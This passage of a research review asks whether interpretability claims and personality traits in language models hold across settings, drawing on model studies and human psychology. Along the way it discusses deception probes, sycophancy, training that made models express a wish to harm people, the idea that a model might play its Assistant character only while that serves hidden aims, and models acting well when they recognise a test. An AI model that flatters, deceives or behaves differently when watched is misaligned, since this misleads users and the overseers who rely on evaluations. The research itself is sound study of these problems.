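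The groups depend partly on how much similarity is required. With a looser standard, all 64 types formed a single group, so they share some important connections. The evidence is also a correlation between circuits and accuracy, so the model might use much the same method throughout and make more mistakes on some problems. Running the circuit for one order on problems in the other would also help to decide this. Still, Sun's results are a reason not to extend the finding about copying to every skill.

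### Stating how far a claim reaches

Several researchers have proposed ways to make the limits of such claims explicit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi and colleagues, uses a distinction from Judea Pearl between three kinds of evidence, and illustrates it with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- *Association*: a probe predicts from the activations at some layer whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be read from the layer, but not that the layer produces it.
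- *Intervention*: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism or that the effect will occur with new jailbreaks.
- *Counterfactual*: for one prompt that got past the model's training, a certain change to the activations would have made it refuse. Without further assumptions, this applies only to that prompt.

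Bajwa and Poesio's experiments show that a probe that detects deception does not necessarily provide a way to control it, so the two uses need separate evidence. They added the directions found by their deception probes to the model's activations while it wrote its answers. Some of these directions changed whether the model judged a transcript to be deceptive, but they made the model's own answers hardly more deceptive, as rated by another language model.

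Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which changes to the model they are considering, and which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. In the copying task, for example, many circuits with different connections reproduced the behaviour about equally well, so the evidence supported a claim about the whole group of circuits but not about any one of them.

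Sheng and Fu add that researchers should report how they extracted and compared circuits. They trained models to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in different models. The overlap was high when they broke ties between heads by a fixed rule, but it fell sharply when they broke ties at random. For example, if the same 40 heads tie for the highest score in two models and a program always picks the ten lowest-numbered heads, the models will seem to share all ten, even though those heads scored no higher than the other 30.

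A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on the test. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes any of them, so connections outside the circuit contribute to the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with a test that kept only the selected connections. They recommend using the stricter test, repeating the extraction, and running each circuit on the inputs used to find the others.

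A company can reasonably use a probe without knowing exactly what it detects, as long as someone can check the results against the right answers. Google, for example, can measure how often its probes miss attacks and flag harmless prompts, and can retrain them when the errors increase. This is harder for deception, where the probe is meant to detect lies that people can't otherwise recognise. The developer then has to rely on evidence from other cases and needs to know what those cases have in common with the new one. Bajwa and Poesio recommend test sets that differ from the training data as much as the intended use does.

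A claim may also have to carry over to another model, since companies often replace their models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five ways a mechanism might be the same in two models. It might do the same job, appear at the same point in training, occupy a similar position, have the same relations to other components, or correspond to a similar pattern in the weights. A researcher could then claim that two models both have a certain kind of attention head without claiming that it is in the same place in each.

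Trott tested the idea on heads that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia model. For each size, he compared versions trained on the same data from different random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. A developer who retrains a model might therefore expect a simple mechanism like this one to appear again, but would have to search for its new location.

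## Whether language models have traits that hold across settings

A model could show a capability in only one setting, but a trait is a lasting tendency, so calling a model cautious or agreeable is a claim about its behavior across many settings. Researchers often base such claims on personality questionnaires written for people. Most use the Big Five, which describes personality by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency towards worry and low mood).

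### How a model fills in a questionnaire

The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements. The researcher puts a statement into a prompt and asks the model for a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 6 before averaging. Suppose a model gives "I am extraverted" a 4 and "I am introverted" a 2. The second answer becomes 6 − 2 = 4, and the extraversion score is 4.

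This score is evidence of a trait only if it passes three checks. First, the model should get about the same score when the researcher repeats the questionnaire or changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the statements. This check isn't enough alone, because a model that ignored the statements and always answered 4 would pass it. Second, different models should get different scores, or the questionnaire can't be used to distinguish them. Third, the score should predict behaviour outside the questionnaire, so a model that scores high for agreeableness should act more agreeably than others.

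### Whether the answers repeat

For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than 2 million answers from 25 models to the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They put the statements in 250 different orders, reworded them in 100 ways, told the models to play various characters, and compared runs with and without the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. In most of the experiments, the software always chose the most likely token, so these changes, not chance, caused the answers to vary.

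Larger models answered more consistently, but even for models with over 400 billion parameters, the answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Letting a model reason before it answered usually increased the variation. Keeping the earlier questions in the prompt made smaller models much less consistent but made the four largest more consistent. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the statements to suit language models, for example replacing one about being depressed with one about focusing on negative aspects, but the answers varied just as much.

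How much this matters depends on what the scores are used for. The standard deviation of 0.3 is for answers to single statements, while a trait score averages about nine of them. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.3/√9 = 0.1. That would matter little when comparing models that differ by a whole point, but a great deal when they differ by a tenth. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but they measured answers to questionnaires, which they acknowledge may not reflect how models behave.

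Other studies also find partial stability. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that answers to repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model gave them, though a model is harder to recognise from its profile in another language. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which tested 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters, attributes a substantial share of the explained variation to features of the prompt.

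The scaffold around a model also affects how stable its traits are. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), five runs under neutral conditions gave nearly the same personality profile, but the profiles changed when the prompt placed the system in a particular location or described an event. These changes were limited for models on their own. With AutoGen, a framework for building agents, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points on the benchmark's scale for several of the locations. Testing only the bare models would have missed most of this instability.

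### Whether the scores tell models apart

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the statements in five questionnaires adequately describe the traits when applied to a language model. The statements written for people did not, but some adapted versions did, and the researchers used the best of these.

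Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variation in scores. Scores on four of the five traits had correlations of at least 0.92, so a model that scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other three. Comparisons of models before and after they were trained as assistants suggested that this training moves scores towards socially desirable answers.

That training may help explain why the models look so alike. If companies all reward friendly, diligent and calm replies, their models will tend to give similar answers, and traits that vary separately in people will rise together in the models. The models could then share a real tendency to be pleasant, but a developer choosing between two of them would learn almost nothing from their scores.

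The differences that remain may have little to do with personality. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models often agree both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) studied this kind of response bias in 56 models, using questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and compared the results with large samples of people. They attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models to a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question.

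Such a bias can look like a trait. Suppose model A answers 4 to every statement and model B answers 2. If all ten statements on a scale describe the trait directly, A scores 4 and B scores 2. Every statement separates the models in the same way, so the scale appears highly reliable. If five of the ten describe the opposite of the trait and are scored in reverse, both models score 3. Meyer and colleagues found that the share of statements where the bias and the trait pull in opposite directions almost entirely predicts how reliable a questionnaire appears.

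They conclude that the profiles are not properties of the models at all. This is slightly overstated, because a steady habit of agreeing with statements would itself be a tendency of the model, though not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable profiles but does not compare them with behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for 12 models. It uses a card game that rewards and punishes risk, a test of stereotyped associations, factual questions where the model states its confidence, and, to measure sycophancy, moral dilemmas where a user disagrees with the model's first answer.

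Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Models told to play an agreeable character described themselves as far more agreeable but deferred to users barely more often.

Comparing models with people sets a demanding standard, because a questionnaire score could predict a model's behaviour in a way that has no human parallel. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by turning questionnaire statements into situations and asking what the model would do. Across 25 models and four traits, the models' self-descriptions still often failed to predict how they ranked in these situations. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026), tests of sexism, racism and morality predicted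 behaviour no better. Their scores were moderately reliable, but some correlated negatively with behaviour in related tasks. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire results with models' answers to real users' queries and found that the questionnaires gave a misleading picture of the models.

### Asking about one kind of behaviour

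Broad traits may be the wrong thing to ask about, and psychologists have long disputed how well they predict what people do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which concerns attitudes and intentions towards one specific action. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious.

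They tested 11 models on four tasks similar to those in the earlier study, in 54 conditions per model that varied the system prompt, the randomness of the output and other details. In some runs the questions and the task were in the same conversation, and in others the task started a new one. They then calculated, within each model, how closely its answers followed its behaviour from one condition to the next. The last column below gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two kinds of run:

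| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one kind of run and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For the first three tasks, the average correlation within a conversation was 0.40, about what studies of people find for intentions. No Big Five trait exceeded 0.07 on any of these tasks, so the wording of the questions was part of the problem. In the stereotype task, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. Including this task lowers the average to 0.25.

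For sycophancy, the link between models' stated intentions and their behaviour disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. The models described their intentions in much the same way whether the conversation was shared or separate, but they behaved differently. In three models, the conditions that produced more sycophancy in one setup mostly produced less in the other, with correlations of about −0.9 or below. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. Averaged over the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive link across conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent, but did not restore the link in any of the other nine.

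These correlations concern changes within a model, so they don't directly measure whether it has a stable trait. If a model gave the same answers and took the same risks in all 54 conditions, its tendency would be as stable as possible, but there would be no correlation to calculate. The study is better evidence about what self-descriptions can predict. A company that wants to use them to forecast a model's behaviour in a product should follow Kocielnik and colleagues' advice and ask the questions in a separate conversation, since the product's users won't give the model a questionnaire first.

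### Features that change how a trait appears

Researchers can also look for traits in a model's activations. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this in *From Representations to Behaviors* with an 8-billion-parameter model and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions. Both reactions in a pair responded to the same situation, but one showed a high level of the trait and the other a low level, so a feature that was active for only one of them was more likely to reflect the trait than the topic. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high-conscientiousness reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they reworded the texts, the numbers were 349 and 20.

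Zhang and colleagues then strengthened or reversed each feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations. These are the shares of valid answers in which it chose an option that showed a high level of the trait:

| Trait | Feature reversed | No change | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
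| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The intervention could raise or lower all five traits, though openness barely moved. At least 94% of the answers remained valid, so the intervention hadn't just made the model incoherent. The same changes affected how well the model did on social tasks. For instance, strengthening agreeableness helped with managing anger but hurt performance on some tasks that required the model to get things done.

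This is better evidence for something trait-like than a questionnaire score, because one internal change had related effects in many situations. But it comes from one small model, and a feature needed a clear effect on only one of the selection questions to qualify. The experiment also doesn't show that the feature stays at the same level when nobody intervenes. The feature's effect might also change during a conversation, as it did for the direction that Lampinen and colleagues added.

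*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring a trait's level. It calculates trait scores from the activations of three models, and these scores varied less than questionnaire scores when the researchers reworded the prompts. This stability is useful if the scores also predict behaviour, but stable scores can still measure something other than the intended trait.

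### The Assistant as a character

If a model has features for both high and low agreeableness, whose agreeableness do they represent? Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, propose an answer in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), though they say the idea is not original to them. Developers first train a language model to predict text of all kinds. Representing what someone in a story wants and believes helps the model predict what that person will say next, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the theory, this second stage mainly refines the model's picture of who the Assistant is.

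The theory accounts for some surprising results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. The effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which made writing it a sign of following instructions.

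There is also evidence from models' activations. Marks and colleagues cite work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in these activations with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. The same direction exists in models before the second stage of training. Emotional conversations could move a model away from that end, and its behaviour then became less like the Assistant's.

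On this account, a trait such as caution or flattery belongs to the character the model plays. The weights can produce many characters, much as a novelist can write both a coward and a hero, but training has made one of them, the Assistant, the default. The conversation can change how the model plays the Assistant or bring out a different character. A company could therefore get different traits from the same weights by changing the system prompt, and this would not show that the default character is unstable. People who think traits belong to the model could reply that the default is itself a disposition of the weights.

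In experiments with assigned characters, models' descriptions of themselves did not always match their behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) followed models instructed to play a character through long conversations. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but observers' ratings of how strongly the conversation expressed the most intense characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the form of the instructions. Similarly, in the study by Han and colleagues, an instruction to be agreeable changed what models said about themselves much more than what they did. Perhaps the Assistant was only describing itself as the prompt required, without playing the part. If so, a questionnaire can't reveal which character is producing the behaviour.

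Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those aims. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that goal. In the last two cases, the system could still surprise a developer who knew everything about the Assistant.

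An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows why this is hard to settle. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would get a probability problem, a kind of task it tends to prefer, and tails meant it would get a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its second stage of training, the model gave the two results about equal probability over many versions of the test. So a preference that seems to belong to the Assistant also affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such results clearly favour any one view. They also say the theory may become less accurate as companies do more second-stage training.

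### Missing traits or the wrong test

The failures of questionnaires could mean that models have no stable traits, or that they have traits that questionnaires written for people don't measure. If the second explanation is right, better questions should help. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with a questionnaire designed for language models. From 240 candidate questions, the researchers kept 100 that formed five groups, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. None of the five had a statistically reliable correlation with a Big Five trait.

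The scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, and the same five groups appeared when the researchers split the data in half. This suggests that the models' answers are not mere noise, although a steady response bias could also produce stable scores. But when the researchers measured the same tendencies with direct questions and with described situations, the two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067. Better questions therefore solved only part of the problem. Models may have stable tendencies that they can't accurately describe, in which case no questionnaire will work well.

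To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure behaviour without relying on questionnaires, which a model can also easily recognise as tests. They could take 20 models and a few narrow tendencies, such as giving way when a user objects. They could observe each model several times in a dozen settings, including a plain chat, a long conversation and an agent with tools, and have coders score the transcripts without knowing which model produced them. The results would point to different conclusions:

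- If the models keep roughly the same order in every setting, they have a stable trait, and a questionnaire that fails to predict it is a poor measure.
- If each model is consistent within a setting but the order changes between settings, its tendency is a profile across settings, and a single score will mislead.
- If a model behaves differently each time even in the same setting, there is no stable trait to measure at that level.

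Researchers could then repeat the experiment with system prompts that assign different characters. Under the persona selection model, a tendency should hold across settings while the language model plays the same character, and may change when it plays another. Researchers could also record the activity of the features that Zhang and colleagues found, without altering them, and check whether that activity in one setting predicts behaviour in the next.

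Nobody has yet run the whole experiment, but partial results suggest that some tendencies hold across settings and others don't. Kocielnik and colleagues found that stereotyped associations followed almost the same pattern with and without the questionnaire, but sycophancy did not. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* found that models ranked 50 outcomes in mostly the same order across contexts, but their rankings in more subjective categories shifted, as did the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another. Flattery also differed between APIs and chat websites in Wang and colleagues' comparison. A developer who finds that a model's stereotypes are stable therefore can't assume that its tendency to flatter is stable too.

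## Where the comparison with human psychology holds and where it fails

Psychologists asked whether people have traits that hold across settings long before anyone asked the same about models. In the 1920s, Theodore Newcomb collected daily records of how outgoing 51 boys at a summer camp were in 21 situations, including how much they talked at meals and how often they played alone. If some boys were more outgoing than others in general, the ones who talked most at meals should also have been the most sociable elsewhere. Mischel (2004) reports in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14, and that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to change fields.

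### Single acts and averages

Walter Mischel started the person-situation debate with a book in 1968. According to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Mischel's review of studies found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4 between people's behaviour in one situation and in another. The most talkative person at a party is therefore unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the idea of personality. Mischel says he meant that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place.

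Seymour Epstein replied that single acts are too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. Averaging many acts cancels out much of the effect of moods and accidents. The improvement follows the formula for the generalizability coefficient. If single situations correlate at 0.14 on average, as Newcomb found, an average over his 21 situations should correlate with an average over 21 others at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.86/21), or about 0.77. Newcomb's low correlation is therefore compatible with lasting differences between the boys.

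But averaging helps much less with predicting behaviour in one situation. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a boy's average and his behaviour in a single new situation can't exceed the square root of 0.14, or 0.37, however many situations the average includes. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave in one new product has the same problem.

Fleeson had people rate their own behaviour on five traits several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. Yet people's averages in one week had a correlation of about 0.9 with their averages in another. Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Nearly everyone acts shy at some times and outgoing at others, but each person's average hardly changes. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme,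 2014) adds that a full account of a trait must also explain why a person reacts differently to different situations.

People's ratings of themselves can vary widely from moment to moment and still have stable averages. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* followed more than 900 people for six days, and differences between people accounted for only 16 to 26% of the variation in their momentary ratings. If the share is 20% and people rate themselves five times a day, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.90 between weekly averages.

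How much a person varies can also be a lasting characteristic. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, the standard deviation of people's experiences in one week correlated at 0.67 to 0.82 with the standard deviation in the next week for three of the traits. Models may also differ in how much they vary, and a company might reasonably prefer a model with a slightly worse average if its behaviour changes less between settings.

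The correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence for stable traits than it looks. It comes from people's ratings of themselves, and most people spend each week in much the same places and company. It shows that behaviour is stable across a person's usual mix of situations, but not whether it would stay stable if that person changed jobs or moved abroad, and putting a model into a new product is more like moving abroad.

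### If-then profiles

Mischel himself looked for patterns in the variation that averaging removes. In his example, one person is aggressive towards people with less power and friendly towards those with more, and another does the reverse. The two may be equally aggressive on average, but anyone who works for them would notice the difference.

*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a test of this idea at another summer camp, with children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or made them sit out an activity.

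For each situation, the researchers measured how far each child's behaviour was above or below the average for all the children. This removed the effect of the situation itself, so a child didn't count as aggressive just because everyone reacts badly to teasing. They then divided the occasions into two sets, drew up a profile of each child from each set, and correlated the two profiles. If the remaining variation were only noise, the correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk.

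One child was much more verbally aggressive than others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive when other children were friendly. Mischel and Shoda call such patterns *if-then* profiles. They compare a person's average behavior to a description of climate, which is enough to know that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but is little use for forecasting tomorrow's weather.

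These correlations are moderate at best, and each child's profile had only five points. The camp treated children with behaviour problems, whose reactions may be unusually distinct. Among the three unpleasant situations alone, the average correlation was 0.48 for verbal aggression but only 0.08 for whining, so a stable profile for one kind of behaviour does not guarantee a stable profile for another.

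Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of 63 college students. Those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but the correlation between their profiles was near 0.5, compared with close to zero for the others. People's self-descriptions may therefore reflect a pattern in their behaviour even when they don't predict a high or low score in every situation. Researchers could test whether the same is true of models, whose questionnaire answers often fail to predict their behaviour.

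### Arithmetic in the street and on paper

The debate about personality concerned what people tend to do, but abilities also vary with the setting. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold fruit and other goods in Recife, Brazil. The researchers acted as customers and asked what purchases would cost or how much change was due. About a week later, they gave each child a written test of the same kinds of sums, some as word problems and some as bare arithmetic.

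The children solved 98.2% of the problems in the street, 73.7% of the word problems and 36.8% of the bare sums. One child correctly told a customer that four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each would cost 140. On paper, the same child worked out 35 × 4 by the method taught in school, added the carried 2 at the wrong point and wrote 200.

The location explains only part of the gap, because the word problems and the bare sums belonged to the same test. The form of the question seems to have affected which method the children used. At the stall they built up the answer from familiar prices, while on bare sums they tried a procedure they hadn't mastered. They could find the price of four coconuts but couldn't reliably carry out school multiplication, and "can multiply 35 by 4" could refer to either skill. With only five children, the percentages are rough, but each child served as his or her own comparison.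 The earlier practice should have helped on paper, so it can't explain the lower scores there.

People who think abilities belong to the person can fairly say that the children could do the arithmetic all along and that this ability didn't show up on the written test, but that wouldn't help anyone predict the children's marks at school. Anyone who had seen only the written test would have underestimated them as traders, just as a customer would have overestimated them as pupils.

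Urie Bronfenbrenner had already made a broader complaint in 1977, when he wrote that much of developmental psychology was the science of "the strange behavior of children in strange situations with strange adults". He still wanted psychologists to run rigorous experiments, but in homes and schools too, and to compare the same behaviour in the laboratory and elsewhere. This treats the laboratory as one more setting whose effects need study.

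### Participants who guess the purpose

Martin Orne studied how being in a laboratory affects adults' behavior. In a 1962 paper, he describes giving people about 2,000 sheets of random numbers, each of which required 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches, told them to keep working and said he would return eventually. He gave up after five and a half hours, while the participants were still working. Orne then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next, and they kept working for hours. Many assumed the task had a hidden purpose, such as testing their endurance.

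Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for the cues that suggest an experiment's purpose. Participants who want to be useful may act on these cues, and the experiment then measures their guess about what the researcher wants. He proposed describing the procedure to similar people who don't take part and asking them how they would behave. If their answers match the real participants' behaviour, the cues alone might explain the result.

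Evaluation awareness in models raises a similar problem, and Orne's check would be easy to adapt. A researcher could describe a safety test to a model, ask what a well-behaved assistant would do, and compare the answer with what the model does when it takes the test in a separate conversation. If the two matched, the researcher couldn't tell from the test whether the model was really well behaved or acting a part, since either could produce a match.

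### Studying animals where they live

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have a further reason to leave the laboratory, because they may not know in advance what to test. Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees make tools to fish for termites when many scientists thought only people made tools. Captivity can also create the behaviour under study. Early research on captive wolves described packs in which unrelated animals fought for the rank of "alpha". L. David Mech, who had helped spread that idea, later reported that a typical wild pack is a family led by the parents.

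Researchers can sometimes correct a laboratory mistake without fieldwork, however. The primatologist Frans de Waal recounts that scientists once believed people were far better than other primates at recognising faces, because the other primates had done badly in tests that used human faces. Apes did well when researchers showed them faces of their own species, still in a laboratory.

Williams and colleagues' use of real conversations is close to fieldwork for language models. Such records can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test, but they don't show on their own why a model did something, because real users differ in many ways at once.

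### What carries over to models

A language model's behavior in one setting is a poor sample of its behavior in general. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, instructed language models to be high or low in each Big Five trait, then placed them in four conversations: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a talk with someone in distress. Another model rated the personality expressed in each transcript. The ratings for high and low instructions differed more in the small talk and the joint decision than in the dispute and the talk with the distressed person. A researcher who tried only the dispute would have concluded that the instructions had little effect.

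They suggest that such variation may reflect the kind of flexibility that Fleeson describes in people. But the setting made almost no difference to their word counts. Models instructed to be agreeable scored between 10.3 and 10.4 for positive emotion in all four conversations, while those with the opposite instructions scored 4.6 or 4.7. Even for the ratings, the experiment would need Mischel and Shoda's second step, repeating the conversations to see whether each model shows the same pattern again.

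Averages can also hide a stable pattern in a model's behaviour. Suppose one model gives way when a user claims to be an expert but not when a user merely insists, while another does the reverse. If they give way equally often overall, a flattery benchmark will score them the same, even though a hospital whose users are all doctors should prefer the second. To find such patterns, researchers need to group settings by the features that affect behaviour. Mischel and Shoda did this by grouping situations by events such as "an adult warned the child" rather than by places such as "the dining hall". They found these features by asking how children and staff at the camp described one another, but the features people notice may not be the ones that affect a model.

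Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same behaviour in two settings. Zhang and colleagues use the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that different actions can express one trait. Agreeableness may appear as reassurance in one conversation and as compromise in another, so a coder who looks only for kind words would miss the compromise.

The third lesson, that the laboratory is itself a situation, applies to even the plainest prompt. Some experiments suggest that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a similar way, inserting a short, irrelevant story before each moral choice, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Even when one option was clearly right, unpleasant stories reduced how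 often a small Llama model chose it by more than 30 percentage points on average.

Pleasant and neutral stories also made this model choose worse, so much of that fall was not due to unpleasantness. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered each model's average by at most a little over 10 points. Three of the four models were small, and several of the effects were not statistically significant in the fourth, GPT-4.1, so the results don't show that leading models' moral choices are this fragile. They do show that including a story in the prompt affects the answers, so results from prompts without one may not carry over to longer prompts.

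### A model does nothing between inputs

A person left alone in an empty room still fidgets, daydreams and gets bored, but a model's weights produce nothing until software supplies an input. This might seem to support the view that capabilities and traits exist only in a setting, because a model has no neutral behaviour for a setting to change.

People, like models, are always observed in some situation. Even an empty room is a situation, and an unusual one. Psychologists have no neutral baseline, so they compare people with each other. In Mischel and Shoda's profiles, for example, zero is the average for other children in the same situation. Researchers can compare models in the same way, so they can describe a model's traits or its profile even though it has no resting state.

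A more important difference is that people partly choose their situations, whereas customers and developers choose most of a model's. An outgoing person who seeks out parties will have more chances to be outgoing, and such choices may explain some of the stability in people's weekly averages. A model's average behaviour in use reflects the choices of its customers and developers as well as its weights, so it may change when a company finds new customers.

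### The same weights in many conversations

A company can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, whereas Newcomb could watch a boy in only one place at a time. Tiredness doesn't carry over from one conversation to the next, and memory does only if the scaffold provides it. A profile is therefore much cheaper to measure in a model than in a person. Psychologists needed 167 hours per child to cover five situations, while a researcher with a modest budget can test a model in hundreds.

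In a study of whether traits differ between models or predict their behaviour, a million answers from one model are still evidence about only one individual. Many models also come from the same few companies and learn from overlapping data, so 20 models may provide less independent evidence than 20 people.

It's also unclear whether the weights are the right equivalent of a person. If one conversation can't affect another, each might be more like a separate person with the same upbringing, and differences between conversations would resemble differences between people. This objection is strongest when the prompts assign different characters. For a developer who wants to know what a product will do, the weights are still the more useful unit to study, because any fault in them carries over to every conversation.

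### Rerunning a conversation with one change

A psychologist can't erase a participant's memory and start again. The children in Recife had already met similar sums at their stalls when they took the written test. Psychologists usually deal with this by giving different conditions to different people, or by varying the order of the conditions.

With a model, a researcher can copy a conversation up to a chosen message, change one sentence and generate a new reply. Suppose a user mentions being a nurse. The researcher generates 100 replies to the original conversation and 100 to a copy without that remark. If 40 replies in the first set and 65 in the second ask about the patient's dose, the remark lowered the rate by an estimated 25 percentage points in this conversation. The same procedure can start from a real user's conversation, which gives the researcher both naturally occurring material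 and experimental control. The effect of context is therefore easier to measure in models than in people, which is a reason to study models across settings rather than in only one.

The strongest objection is that a researcher can rarely change only one thing. Adding a sentence also makes the prompt longer, moves everything after it and may make the text look more like a test. Shaw and colleagues therefore needed neutral stories, without which they would have attributed the whole 30-point fall to unpleasant content. A precise estimate for one conversation may also not hold in others if the added sentence interacts with the rest of the text. For outside researchers, there is also the problem that a company may change the weights or hidden instructions between two runs.

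### Roles that a prompt assigns

Human participants bring to the laboratory histories, relationships and plans that continue after they leave. Researchers can assign a model a role, such as a shy librarian or a ruthless negotiator, in a one-sentence system prompt, and the model may have no other information about its situation. A trait measured under one prompt may therefore belong to the role, which is a reason not to treat the result as a fact about the weights. However, the prompt also lets researchers keep the role constant while they change the task.

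Orne's experiments suggest that the contrast between people and models is smaller than it seems. Once people accepted the role of participant, they spent hours on additions that they would have refused to do for a friend. Models start each conversation with a default character from training, and instructions to play a different one often change how they describe themselves more than how they behave. The remaining difference is one of degree, which researchers can measure by giving a model several roles in several settings and comparing how much the role and the setting each affect its behaviour.

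### Tests in the training data

A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers. It probably also includes discussions of personality questionnaires, what each statement is supposed to measure, and which answers people admire. This is a reason not to treat a high score on a test given outside the deployment context as evidence that the model will show the same capability in deployment.

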